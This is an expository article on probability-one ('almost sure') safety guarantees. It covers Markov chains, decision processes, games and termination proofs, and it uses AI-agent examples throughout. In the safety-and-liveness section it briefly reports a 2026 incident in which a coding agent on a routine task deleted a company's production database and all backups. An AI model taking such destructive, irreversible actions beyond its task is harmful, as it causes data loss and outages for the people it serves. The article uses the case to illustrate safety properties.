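# Probability-One Safety Guarantees That Still Allow Failing Runs

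## Runs, specifications and what probability one means

In probability theory, an event happens "almost surely" if it has probability one. Such an event is often certain, but it can also have probability one while outcomes without it remain possible. The difference matters for exact claims about systems that involve chance. People make such claims in model checking, where a program compares a mathematical model of a system with a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. They also make them in control engineering, reinforcement learning and, more recently, AI agent safety. In any of these fields, a system can meet its safety specification with probability one and still have possible histories that break it.

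Suppose a software agent sends a request to a server and tries again after each error. Each try succeeds with probability one half, independently of earlier tries. This description allows an endless string of errors, but the chance of n errors in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the endless string has probability zero. The agent therefore eventually succeeds with probability one, even though a run in which it never succeeds is possible. After 20 tries, there is still a 1 in 1,048,576 chance that it has not succeeded.

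### Runs and their probabilities

A run is one complete history of a system from its start. The retry agent has two states, "trying" and "done". From "trying" it moves to "done" with probability 1/2 and stays with probability 1/2, and it never leaves "done". The agent is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and, for each state, a list of probabilities for the next one. These probabilities add up to one and depend only on the present state. Treating every run as infinite is convenient, so Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, extend a finished run by repeating its last state for ever.

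The word "possible" also needs a definition. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, lectures by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, defines a path of the chain as a sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. The run of endless errors is possible in this sense, since each of its steps has probability 1/2. The definition does not depend on the probability of the whole run, so a run can be possible and still have probability zero. "Possible" here means possible in the model. If the server can burn down but the chain has no state for that, the fire is not a failing run of the chain.

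The probability of a set of infinite runs cannot, in general, be found by adding up the probabilities of its individual runs, so the standard method starts from finite beginnings. The probability of a finite beginning is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and this is also the probability of the set of all runs that share the beginning (a "cylinder set"). For the retry agent, the set of all runs that open with two errors has probability 1/4. Two rules extend these probabilities to other sets. The probabilities of non-overlapping sets add up, even for an infinite list of sets, and the probability of the runs outside a set is one minus the probability of the set. Exactly one assignment of probabilities agrees with the finite beginnings and obeys these rules, and mathematicians call it the probability measure on runs. The construction is decades old, and *Specification-Guided Path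 Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) still presents it in the same form.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a sender that, on each attempt, sends its message with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and waits a step with probability 0.01 because the channel is busy. To find the probability that the message gets through without any failure, they list the finite beginnings of runs in which it succeeds at once, after one wait, after two waits, and so on. The probabilities of these beginnings are 0.98, 0.01 × 0.98, 0.01² × 0.98, and so on, and they sum to 98/99.

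The same method works for the retry agent. The probability that it first succeeds on the first try is 1/2, on the second 1/4, on the third 1/8, and so on. These probabilities sum to 1, so the probability that it never succeeds is 1 − 1 = 0. *Verifying Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Katoen, 2011) gives the general method, which finds the probability of eventually reaching the goal by adding the probabilities of all the finite beginnings of runs that end on a first arrival there.

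### Agents that choose

So far the agent has had no decisions to make. Suppose that while it is trying, it can either send the request again or wait a step. The model is now a Markov decision process. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross et al., 2026) describes this as a model in which the agent picks an action in each state and the environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state and the action.

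The runs of such a process have no probabilities until a policy determines how actions are chosen. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks the next action, in general from the whole history so far. Fixing the policy turns the process into a Markov chain, so the earlier construction applies. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the probability of a finite beginning of a run as the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the policy takes the action and the probability that the environment responds with the next state.

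The retry agent's probability of success depends on its policy. If it always sends, it succeeds with probability one; if it always waits, it fails with probability one. For a case in between, suppose the agent sends at step k with probability 2/(k+1)², so 1/2 at the first step, 2/9 at the second and 1/8 at the third, and otherwise waits. Every step has some chance of success, but these chances shrink so fast that the probability of no success in n steps is (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which decreases to a limit of one half. A run without any success therefore has probability one half under this policy, whereas under "always send" such a run is possible but has probability zero.

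It also matters whose choices the policy represents. Writers on verification often call a policy an "adversary" or a "scheduler", because the open choices may depend on an unknown environment or on the timing of parallel programs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore read a claim such as "success has probability at least 0.95" as a claim about every policy, so even the worst policy must meet the bound. If a designer controls the choices, it is enough that one policy meets it.

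All of this also applies to language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy in a Markov decision process and checks the resulting chain with the existing model checker Storm. For agents without a known model, *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that learns a Markov chain from the agent's observed behaviour. It guarantees, with confidence at least 1−δ, that an estimated probability lies within ε of the true one. However, an estimate with error ε cannot distinguish a failure of probability zero from one whose probability is positive and smaller than ε.

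### When "almost surely" and "surely" agree

Suppose the agent always sends, but gives up after 20 tries. There are now 21 outcomes: success on one of the 20 tries, or no success at all. Each has positive probability. An event with probability one must include all 21, because leaving out even the least likely would lower its probability by about a millionth. For the same reason, "almost surely" and "surely" mean the same thing whenever there are finitely many outcomes and each has positive probability.

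If there is no limit on the number of tries, the possible outcomes are success on the kth try, for every k, and never succeeding. The successes have a total probability of one, so never succeeding has probability zero. The two notions differ only when a possible outcome has probability zero. An infinite set of outcomes allows this but does not guarantee it, since each outcome can have a positive probability (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), and then the two notions agree. It is also possible for every outcome to have probability zero. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, including the one that comes up, so "probability zero" cannot mean "does not happen".

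Kwiatkowska and colleagues show the difference between a property that holds on every path and one that holds with probability one, using the example of tossing a coin until it lands tails. Tails comes up with probability one, but not every path of the model leads to tails, because the coin could land heads forever. A model checker returns both results for the same model, and they do not conflict.

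The infinite run is an idealisation for systems with no fixed cap on the number of steps, such as a server process or an agent that retries until something stops it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for agents built on language models, instead defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions. If there is also a fixed cap on the number of steps, and finitely many things can happen at each, the finite case applies and every possible failure has positive probability.

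### Safety and liveness

A specification is a condition that each run either satisfies or does not, and a failing run is a possible run that does not satisfy it. Most specifications use the words "always" and "eventually", in narrower senses than in conversation. "Always X" is true of a run if X holds at every moment of it. "Eventually X" is true of a run if X holds at one or more moments, however late. A run therefore breaks "always X" exactly when "eventually not X" is true of it. "Always eventually X" means that X keeps recurring forever. In conversation, "the agent always succeeds in the end" usually means that it succeeds in every run, but the technical "always" refers to the moments of a single run.

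In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into two classes. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His example of a liveness property was termination, meaning that the program stops if its input is correct.

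"The agent never deletes the production database" and "the agent never reads customer data without having authenticated" are safety properties. The second is close to an example that Dantas and colleagues write in temporal logic. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls a finite beginning of a run a "bad prefix" if every continuation violates the property. Bad prefixes can be short. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent on a routine task in April 2026 deleted a rental-software company's database and all its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The run would still violate the first property even if all the data were recovered, because that property forbids the deletion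 itself.

AI systems also have ordinary liveness properties, such as the assistant eventually answering the user's question or the coding agent eventually finishing its task. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite execution can still be extended to satisfy, so no finite observation refutes it. An assistant that has been silent for an hour may still answer. The retry agent's specification, "eventually succeeds", is a liveness property, and only the infinite run of errors violates it.

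"The agent eventually halts after the operator presses stop" is technically a liveness property, though most people would call it a safety property. Adding a deadline ("halts within ten seconds") makes it a safety property in the technical sense too, because once ten seconds pass without a halt, the violation is clear and cannot be undone. An idle system obeys every prohibition on acting, but it can miss a deadline. Deadlines are therefore an exception to the remark in the newsletter Computer Things that a system satisfies all safety properties if it sits there and does nothing.

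Many specifications combine safety and liveness. For example, "the agent asks for approval at some point, and deploys nothing before then" combines a liveness property (the first clause) with a safety property (the second). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

### Two questions about failure

Does a failing run exist? And how probable is failure within the time, and over the number of runs, that matter? These are separate questions, and an answer to either can leave the other wide open. For the retry agent that always sends and never gives up, the answer to the existence question is yes, whatever the chance of success per try, so long as it lies strictly between zero and one. The probability of never succeeding is zero for all such values too. The probability of failure within a given number of tries, on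 the other hand, varies enormously:

| Chance of success per try | No success in 20 tries | No success in 1,000 tries | No success ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 1 in a million | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | 0 |
| 1/100 | 82% | about 1 in 23,000 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 98% | 37% | 0 |

An engineer who knows only that the agent succeeds with probability one cannot tell which row describes it. Katoen gives both kinds of statement for a protocol in which a ring of computers elects a leader by drawing random numbers, and draws again if no number is unique. One is that the ring almost surely elects a leader eventually, and the other is that it does so within k steps with probability at least 0.8. Only the second includes a number of steps that the engineer could compare with a deadline.

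The number of runs matters in the same way. If one agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing all 20 tries, the probability that at least one of a million independent agents does so is about 61 percent.

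## Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees

An agent that can choose its actions can meet a specification in three standard senses. In the definitions, Φ is the set of runs that satisfy the specification, σ is a policy, and Pr_σ(Φ) is the probability of Φ under σ.

- Sure: there is a policy σ under which every possible run belongs to Φ.
- Almost-sure: there is a policy σ with Pr_σ(Φ) = 1.
- Limit-sure: for every ε > 0 there is a policy σ with Pr_σ(Φ) ≥ 1 − ε.

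*The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2016) gives equivalent definitions. A sure guarantee implies an almost-sure one, because the possible runs under any policy have total probability one. An almost-sure guarantee implies a limit-sure one, because a policy that succeeds with probability one also succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε for every ε > 0.

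An almost-sure guarantee needs a single policy that succeeds with probability one. A limit-sure guarantee allows a different policy for each failure bound ε > 0, and perhaps none of them reaches probability one. The designer can deploy only one policy, so if none does, the deployed agent has a positive probability of failure, which the designer can make as small as they like but cannot remove. A high-probability guarantee is weaker still, because it fixes one ε, such as 1 in 1,000, and does not cover smaller ones.

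A Markov chain involves no choices, so "almost-sure" and "limit-sure" mean the same thing there. If the agent faces an opponent, its policy has to achieve the required probability whatever the opponent does.

### "Always"

A Markov chain satisfies a specification of the form "always safe" with probability one exactly when every run satisfies it. Katoen (2011) proves this in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. If every run is safe, the probability of safety is one. Conversely, suppose that some possible run reaches an unsafe state after n steps. Each of its first n transitions has positive probability, so the probability that a run begins with these transitions is a product of n positive numbers and is also positive. Every run that begins this way is unsafe, so the probability of "always safe" is at most one minus this product, which is less than one.

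The product can be tiny. If the only way to an unsafe state takes thirty steps, each with probability 1/10, the failure has probability 10⁻³⁰, which is small but still positive. The proof requires only that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps, so it works for every safety property, with the bad prefix in place of the path to an unsafe state. It also works for chains with infinitely many states, as long as every possible finite prefix has positive probability, a condition that can fail in a continuous state space.

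If "the agent never deletes the production database" has probability exactly one in a discrete model, the model has no run in which the agent deletes it. But a computed probability of 1 may not be exactly one, because ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻³⁰ to 1. Searching the model for a path to a bad state is therefore a safer way to rule out failing runs than computing a probability.

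So in a discrete model, a probability-one guarantee can still allow failing runs only if the specification has a liveness part, such as the "eventually" in "the agent eventually halts after the operator presses stop".

### "Eventually", with and without a deadline

The equivalence fails for "eventually done", as the retry agent's endless run shows. Katoen's counterexample has the same structure, with a state that can either loop back to itself or exit to the goal.

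In a finite chain, "eventually done" holds on every run only if no run can revisit a state before it is done, because a run that can revisit a state can repeat the same loop forever. A chain with n states that surely reaches its goal therefore does so in fewer than n steps. A system that may retry without limit does not surely reach its goal, however likely each try is to succeed.

The distinction affects the languages engineers use to write specifications. Computation tree logic (CTL) has formulas for "on every run" and "on some run". Probabilistic CTL replaces these with statements about probability, and its qualitative fragment allows only two basic ones, "with probability one" and "with positive probability". Katoen shows that each language can express properties the other cannot. No formula of the qualitative fragment is equivalent to "on every run, eventually done", and no CTL formula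 is equivalent to "eventually done with probability one" on all chains, including infinite ones. The two statements are equivalent under a fairness assumption, which excludes runs that visit a state infinitely often but take one of its exits only finitely often. An engineer who cares whether an endless run exists therefore needs a language that can express "on every run, eventually done", such as CTL.

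Adding a deadline removes the difference between sure and almost-sure guarantees, because it turns "eventually done" into a safety property. By the argument for "always", "done within k steps" has probability one only if every run satisfies it. The retry agent finishes within k steps with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one for every k.

The deadline makes more of the same agent's runs count as failures. Before, the only failing run was the endless string of errors, which has probability zero. Now every run that opens with k errors fails, and these runs have total probability 2⁻ᵏ, so failure is rare but possible with positive probability. This happens whenever someone puts a time limit on a goal that a system reaches almost surely but not surely, because whatever the limit, some runs take longer.

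### Checking a finite chain

A model checker can use the graph of a finite chain, which has an arrow wherever a transition has positive probability, to decide whether the chain reaches its goal with probability one. This does not require calculating any probabilities.

A variant of the retry agent has four states: "trying", "done", "queue" and "helper". From "trying", it succeeds with probability 1/2, tries again with probability 1/4, and puts the task in a queue for a second agent, the helper, with probability 1/4. The helper takes the task and, because of a configuration error, puts it straight back in the queue. So "queue" and "helper" lead to each other with probability one. The "done" state leads only to itself.

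The algorithm first groups the states into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. Here they are {trying}, {done} and {queue, helper}. It then picks out the bottom components, the ones that no arrow leaves. {trying} is not a bottom component, since arrows lead from it to "done" and to "queue", but {done} and {queue, helper} are. The chain reaches its goal with probability one exactly when every bottom component that it can enter without first passing the goal contains a goal state. {queue, helper} does not, so the answer is no. (The actual probability of success is 2/3, because the agent leaves "trying" for "done" twice as often as for "queue".)

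The algorithm works because a run of a finite chain almost surely enters some bottom component and then visits every state in that component infinitely often. Let n be the number of states. From every state, at least one path of at most n steps leads into a bottom component. Let p be the smallest probability, over all starting states, of entering one within n steps. Since there are only finitely many states, p is positive. The probability of staying outside for m blocks of n steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows. The same reasoning, applied to each state inside a bottom component, shows that the run almost surely keeps returning to that state.

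A later version of *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) uses this fact to sketch a proof that almost-sure reachability in a finite chain depends only on the graph. The condition is that whenever a run has not reached the goal, some path to the goal remains open. The four-state agent breaks this condition when it enters the queue.

Suppose someone partly repairs the helper, so that with probability 1/100 it sends the task back to "trying". The states "trying", "queue" and "helper" can then all reach each other, and an arrow leads from them to "done". The only bottom component left is {done}, so the agent succeeds with probability one. The same holds if the helper sends the task back with probability 10⁻⁹. This value affects p, and so the speed of convergence, but (1 − p)ᵐ goes to zero for every positive p. Whether the agent succeeds with probability one therefore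 depends only on which transitions have non-zero probability.

A similar method works for Markov decision processes. It deletes every state with no path to the goal, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, the agent can choose at random among the remaining actions and will reach the goal with probability one, because each state it can visit still has a path there.

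The practical advantage of not having to know the probabilities carries over to agents that see only part of their situation, which Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) study in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*. In their setting, probability one is easier to check than a lower threshold such as 0.99. Whether some policy reaches the goal with probability one is decidable, though hard (EXPTIME-complete), but it is undecidable in general whether any policy reaches it with at least a given probability below one. They also point out that a threshold below one can be difficult to choose when the model simplifies the real system.

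### When the numbers matter

For infinite chains, the graph alone does not determine whether an event has probability one. Katoen's example is a random walk on the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, which moves up one with probability p and down one with probability 1 − p. If the state is an agent's backlog, then at each step either a new task arrives or the agent finishes one, and the question is whether the backlog ever reaches zero.

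Let x be the probability that the walk ever reaches the level below its current one. The walk either steps down, with probability 1 − p, or steps up and then has to come down two levels. So x = (1 − p) + p·x², which has solutions 1 and (1 − p)/p, and x is the smaller of the two. If p is at most 1/2, then x = 1 and the agent clears its backlog with probability one. If p = 3/4, then x = 1/3. Even with p = 0.51, an agent that starts with ten tasks clears them all with a probability of only about 67%.

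The graph is the same for every p strictly between zero and one, so checking the graph cannot distinguish these cases. The argument for finite chains fails here because the shortest path to zero gets longer as the backlog grows, so no fixed number of steps gives every state a positive chance of reaching zero. An unbounded backlog, log or memory can therefore make an almost-sure guarantee depend on the exact rates. The equivalence for "always" still holds because its proof did not assume a finite chain.

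Finite chains have a weakness of their own, at zero. Consider an agent with a state "safe" that leads back to itself with probability one. Every run stays safe forever. Now change the model slightly, so that each step leads to failure with probability 10⁻⁹. The probability of staying safe for n steps becomes (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ:

| Steps | Probability of no failure, at 0 per step | Probability of no failure, at 10⁻⁹ per step |
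|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 1 | 0.999999 |
| One million | 1 | 0.999 |
| One billion | 1 | about 0.37 |
| Ten billion | 1 | about 0.00005 |
| Forever | 1 | 0 |

A change of one part in a billion reduced the probability of staying safe forever from one to zero. The drop is this large because the horizon is infinite. Over a fixed number of steps n, the same change raises the probability of failure by at most n × 10⁻⁹. A change this small can also improve a long-run guarantee, as when the helper's 10⁻⁹ chance of sending a task back raised the probability of eventual success from 2/3 to one.

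A qualitative check tolerates large errors in the positive probabilities, but omitting a possible transition from the model can change its result. Testing cannot establish that a transition has probability zero. For example, a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ per step will pass a billion-step test about 37% of the time. The modeller has to justify a zero from the system's design, for instance by showing that the agent has no credentials for the database.

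### The snowball game

A limit-sure guarantee without an almost-sure one is harder to find. The standard example is the game hide-or-run, which *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) adapts from earlier work. A runner hiding behind a small hill wants to get home, and an opponent has one snowball. In each round, the runner chooses to hide or run, and at the same moment the opponent chooses to wait or throw.

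| | Thrower waits | Thrower throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | another round | snowball gone, runner walks home |
| Runner runs | runner gets home | runner is hit and loses |

Suppose the runner runs with the same probability p > 0 in every round. If the thrower waits forever, the runner gets home with probability one. If the thrower plans to throw in round n, the runner loses only by hiding in the first n − 1 rounds and then running in round n, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹·p. This is largest for n = 1, where it equals p. A thrower who picks the round at random averages over these cases, so cannot do better. The runner therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − p whatever the thrower does. For any ε > 0 the runner can choose p ≤ ε, so the guarantee is limit-sure.

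No policy for the runner achieves probability one against every thrower, though. If a policy never gives running a positive probability while the runner has only hidden and the thrower has only waited, the thrower can wait forever and the runner never gets home. Otherwise there is a first round n in which the runner runs with some probability q > 0. A thrower who waits until round n and then throws hits the runner with probability q, so the runner gets home with probability at most 1 − q.

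The best policies thus have p close to zero, but at p = 0 the runner hides forever and the guaranteed probability of success drops from nearly one to zero. A smaller p also makes the game longer. Against a thrower who waits, the runner takes 1/p rounds on average, so a loss probability of one in a million means an average of a million rounds. De Alfaro and colleagues show that, in general, weaker guarantees come with weaker bounds on the time to reach the goal. With a sure guarantee, the number of states bounds that time. With an almost-sure guarantee, one can bound the expected time but not the time itself, and with a guarantee that is only limit-sure, one can bound neither.

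Simultaneous choice alone does not produce the gap between almost-sure and limit-sure winning. In another of their games, left-or-right, the thrower has endless snowballs and must guess which of two windows the opponent is standing behind. No fixed sequence of throws is certain to hit, since the opponent may always be at the other window. But a thrower who picks a window by coin toss hits with probability 1/2 in each round, and so eventually hits with probability one. After a wrong guess the thrower can try again, whereas in hide-or-run a badly timed run loses the game.

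*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the guarantee two cooperating agents can achieve depends on whether they can toss a common coin. One of two robots must get through a narrow door. In each round, a guard scans one robot. If exactly one robot tries to cross, the team succeeds if the guard is scanning the other robot and can try again if not. If both try at once, they break in the doorway and the team fails permanently.

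With a common coin, the robots can decide in each round which of them goes. They then succeed with probability 1/2 per round and never collide, so the guarantee is almost-sure. Without the coin, suppose each robot crosses independently with probability ε. In each round, the robots succeed with probability ε(1 − ε), collide with probability ε², and otherwise try again. Their probability of eventual success is therefore ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε. A small enough ε brings this as close to 1 as desired, but a smaller ε means a longer wait, and some chance of a collision always remains. As examples of systems without a common source of randomness, Brice and colleagues mention sensors cut off from each other by a network failure and components programmed together but shipped separately.

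### Where the guarantees coincide

Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi (2013) note in *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* that all three guarantees coincide for safety in a finite Markov decision process. The argument for chains extends to this case. Suppose no policy is surely safe. Then whatever the agent does, some sequence of at most n chance outcomes leads to an unsafe state, where n is the number of states. If p is the smallest positive probability in the model, every policy fails with probability at least pⁿ. The chance of success therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to one, so there is no limit-sure guarantee either.

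For "eventually", a finite Markov decision process always has a policy that achieves the highest possible probability of reaching the goal. So if policies can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy reaches it with probability exactly 1, and "limit-sure" and "almost-sure" are again the same. A sure guarantee is still stronger, as the retry agent shows.

Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, compare the guarantees for games with opponents. In a turn-based game only one side chooses at a time. For "eventually", the results for finite models are:

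| Model | Sure and almost-sure | Almost-sure and limit-sure |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | differ | same |
| Markov decision process | differ | same |
| Turn-based game without chance | same | same |
| Turn-based game with chance | differ | same |
| Game with simultaneous choices | differ | differ |

For safety objectives, Brice and colleagues prove that the limit-sure and almost-sure guarantees coincide, even for teams whose members choose simultaneously and share no source of randomness. The sure guarantee then coincides with both, because an opponent who could steer some run into a bad prefix would do so with positive probability.

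The table applies to specifications that are conditions on individual runs. If the specification concerns a whole population, almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees can differ even without an opponent. Doyen and colleagues describe cells that all follow the same policy. At each step, half of the inactive cells become active. The policy can hold active cells back or release them, and a released cell glows for one step. The goal is for all cells to glow at the same time. If the policy holds the cells for k steps and then releases them, a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of them glows together. A large enough k brings this fraction as close to one as desired, but some cells always remain inactive, so no single policy makes the fraction reach one or even approach it over time.

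### One property surely, another almost surely

Designers often have one requirement that must never fail and another that may fail on a set of runs with probability zero. In *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017) study the case where a single policy must satisfy one specification on every run and a second with probability one, or with at least a given probability. Their specifications are parity conditions, which assign a number to each state. A run satisfies a parity condition if the largest number that recurs forever is even. These conditions can express combinations of "always" and "eventually", including "always eventually".

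In the paper's opening example, retold here with backups, an agent can back up its data with an automatic method that works with probability 1/2 per try, or page an operator, which always works. Every run must contain infinitely many backups, and with probability one, the agent must page the operator only finitely often.

The agent can satisfy both requirements by allowing more automatic tries for each successive backup. For the ith backup, it makes up to i tries and pages the operator only if all of them fail. Each backup takes a bounded number of steps, so every run contains infinitely many backups. The agent pages the operator for the ith backup with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so the expected total number of pages is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Because this expectation is finite, the total number of pages is finite with probability one, and both requirements hold. In some runs, every automatic try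 fails and the agent pages the operator for every backup, but these runs have probability zero.

This policy needs an unbounded counter, and no finite-memory policy can replace it. A finite-memory policy turns the process into a finite chain, which almost surely ends up in a bottom component. If the agent ever pages the operator in that component, it does so infinitely often with probability one, which violates the second requirement. If it never pages the operator there, an endless string of automatic failures is possible, which violates the first. For example, with a fixed limit of 30 tries, the agent still makes every backup, but it pages the operator on average once in about a billion backups and almost surely never stops doing so. An operator would hardly notice the difference, but the probability that the second requirement holds falls from one to zero.

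*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2018) examines all the ways of combining two guarantees. Requiring two properties surely is the same as requiring their conjunction surely. The same holds for two almost-sure requirements, because the intersection of two probability-one sets of runs also has probability one. The difficult combinations pair a sure requirement with an almost-sure or limit-sure one. For a single parity condition in a Markov decision process, "almost-sure" and "limit-sure" coincide. Chatterjee and Piterman show that they differ once a second condition must hold surely, even without an opponent.

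In *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Gaba (2026) finds the same separation for performance specifications. Each step of a run earns a payoff. From some point on, the average payoff counted from any step must reach a given threshold within a fixed number of steps, called the window. In Gaba's example, with a two-step window, the agent must surely achieve an average of 1 and almost surely an average of 5.

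The agent starts in a state where it can stay and collect enough reward to meet the lower threshold. It can also make an attempt, which leads either to a state that meets the higher threshold forever or back to the start. A failed attempt earns too little reward to meet either threshold. To reach the better state with probability one, the agent has to keep trying until it succeeds. But if every attempt fails, the run misses even the lower threshold, which must hold surely. If the agent gives up after N failed attempts and stays where it is, every run meets the lower threshold, and the probability of meeting the higher one approaches one as N grows. The agent can therefore combine a sure guarantee for the lower threshold with a limit-sure guarantee for the higher one, but not with an almost-sure guarantee.

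In this example, one policy meets the lower threshold by staying at the start, and another meets the higher one by continuing to try. Separate proofs for the two policies would therefore not show that one agent can meet both requirements. In a second example of Gaba's, even the limit-sure combination is impossible. After a failed attempt, the agent does not return to the start and may, with probability zero, get stuck in a low-reward loop. It cannot give up, so even a single attempt makes it possible to miss the lower threshold.

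For a sure requirement combined with a limit-sure one, Gaba shows that two stages are enough. The first stage removes every state from which the agent cannot surely meet the lower threshold, along with the actions that might lead to such a state. The second checks whether the agent can meet the higher threshold with probability one in what remains. In the second example, the first stage removes the attempt itself, so the better state is no longer reachable from the start.

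## Termination with probability one, and how long it takes

The retry agent that always sends needs two tries on average. Suppose it also waits after each error, one second the first time and twice as long each time after that. The kth error happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ and is followed by a wait of 2ᵏ⁻¹ seconds, so each possible error adds half a second to the expected waiting time, and the total over all k is infinite. The agent still succeeds with probability one, so stopping with probability one does not guarantee a finite average running time.

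### Three forms of termination

Computer scientists study this for probabilistic programs, which are ordinary programs that can also make random choices. Such a program may leave other choices to a scheduler, the policy of a Markov decision process. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, distinguish three properties:

- Almost-sure termination: under every scheduler, the program stops with probability one.
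- Positive almost-sure termination: under every scheduler, the expected running time is finite.
- Bounded almost-sure termination: a single finite number bounds the expected running time under all schedulers.

Each property implies the ones above it. Even the last one bounds only the average, so individual runs can still be arbitrarily long.

Positive and bounded termination are the same for a program that leaves no choices open, but they can differ when a scheduler makes choices. For example, a job might stop with probability 1/2 in each round. If it survives, its workload quadruples, and the scheduler either starts another round or makes the job do its work, one step per unit, and then stop. If the scheduler waits for k survived rounds, the job gets that far with probability 2⁻ᵏ and then takes 4ᵏ steps, which adds 2ᵏ steps to the expected time. The expected time is finite for every k, and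 if the scheduler always starts another round, the job stops after two rounds on average. But 2ᵏ has no upper limit, so no single bound on the expected time holds for all schedulers. (The schedulers here choose deterministically, as in Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's definition.) If the workload grew by one step per round instead, the expected time would stay below three steps for every scheduler.

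If a finite Markov chain terminates with probability one, its expected termination time is finite. When the chain has n states and a probability of at least p > 0 of stopping within any n steps, summing the bound from the previous section gives an expected time of at most n/p. An infinite expected time requires something that can grow without limit, such as a backlog or a wait that keeps doubling.

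### The symmetric random walk

The symmetric random walk is the standard example of a process that stops almost surely but takes infinitely long on average. It is the backlog from the previous section with p = 1/2, so at each step either a new task arrives or the agent finishes one, with equal probability. The agent starts with one task and stops when it has none, which happens with probability one by the earlier equation for x.

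Let e be the expected number of steps the walk needs to get one level lower. The first step either does so or takes the walk one level up, after which it must come down two. So e = 1 + ½ · 2e = 1 + e. No finite number satisfies this equation, so the expected time is infinite.

If the probability of a new task is p, the equation becomes e = 1 + 2pe, so e = 1/(1 − 2p) for p below 1/2. The agent needs 50 steps on average at p = 0.49 and 500 at p = 0.499. A small error in the estimate of p can turn a short average time into an infinite one.

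Most runs of the symmetric walk are short, and half of all runs end at the first step, but the rare long runs make the average length infinite. After an even number n of steps, the probability that the walk is still going equals the probability that n tosses of a fair coin give exactly as many heads as tails, which is about 0.8/√n. About 8% of runs are unfinished after 100 steps, 0.8% after 10,000 and 0.08% after a million. Halving the unfinished share takes four times as many steps.

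If a simulation of the walk cuts off every run at 10,000 steps, the average length is about 160 steps. With a cut-off at a million steps, it is about 1,600. The average keeps growing with the cut-off, so neither figure estimates a property of the walk itself.

### Proving termination with a supermartingale

A programmer can prove that a loop without random choices stops by finding a whole number that gets smaller in every iteration and cannot fall below zero. If the loop makes random choices, the quantity only has to get smaller on average. A ranking supermartingale is a function V that assigns each state a nonnegative number and whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount c > 0 in each step until the program stops.

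McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, use a small loop as their first example. A variable x starts at some positive whole number. In each iteration, the program tosses a fair coin and either subtracts one from x or leaves it alone, and it stops when x reaches zero. The proof with V = x goes as follows:

1. V is never negative, because x moves down through the whole numbers and the loop stops at zero.
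2. After one iteration, the expected value of V is ½(x − 1) + ½x = x − ½, so V falls by ½ on average.
3. After any number of iterations, the expected value of V has therefore fallen by ½ times the expected number of iterations so far. It started at x and cannot be negative, so that expected number is at most 2x.
4. The expected running time is thus at most 2x iterations. A process that ran forever with positive probability would have an infinite expected time, so the loop stops with probability one.

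The requirement that x be a whole number matters because from x = ½ the loop moves to −½, −1½ and so on, and never hits zero. McIver and colleagues therefore include an invariant in the proof, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every iteration preserves. Here the invariant is "x is a non-negative whole number".

V must also be non-negative in states where the loop has already stopped. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (Takisaka, Qing and Zhang, 2026) gives a known counterexample that shows why. A loop runs as long as x ≥ 0, and x starts at 0. In the first iteration, x jumps to −4 with probability 1/4. In the next, it jumps to −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected value of x falls by exactly one in every iteration, and x is non-negative for as long as the loop runs. Yet the probability that the loop ever stops is at most 1/4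 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The average falls because of ever larger but ever rarer jumps, which at least half of runs never make.

### When the average does not fall

A ranking supermartingale guarantees a finite expected termination time, so none can exist for the symmetric random walk, whose expected time is infinite. An older rule by McIver and Morgan requires a whole-number distance to termination that has an upper bound and decreases with at least some fixed positive probability in each iteration. The distance need not decrease on average. The walk does not satisfy this rule either, because its distance from zero has no upper bound.

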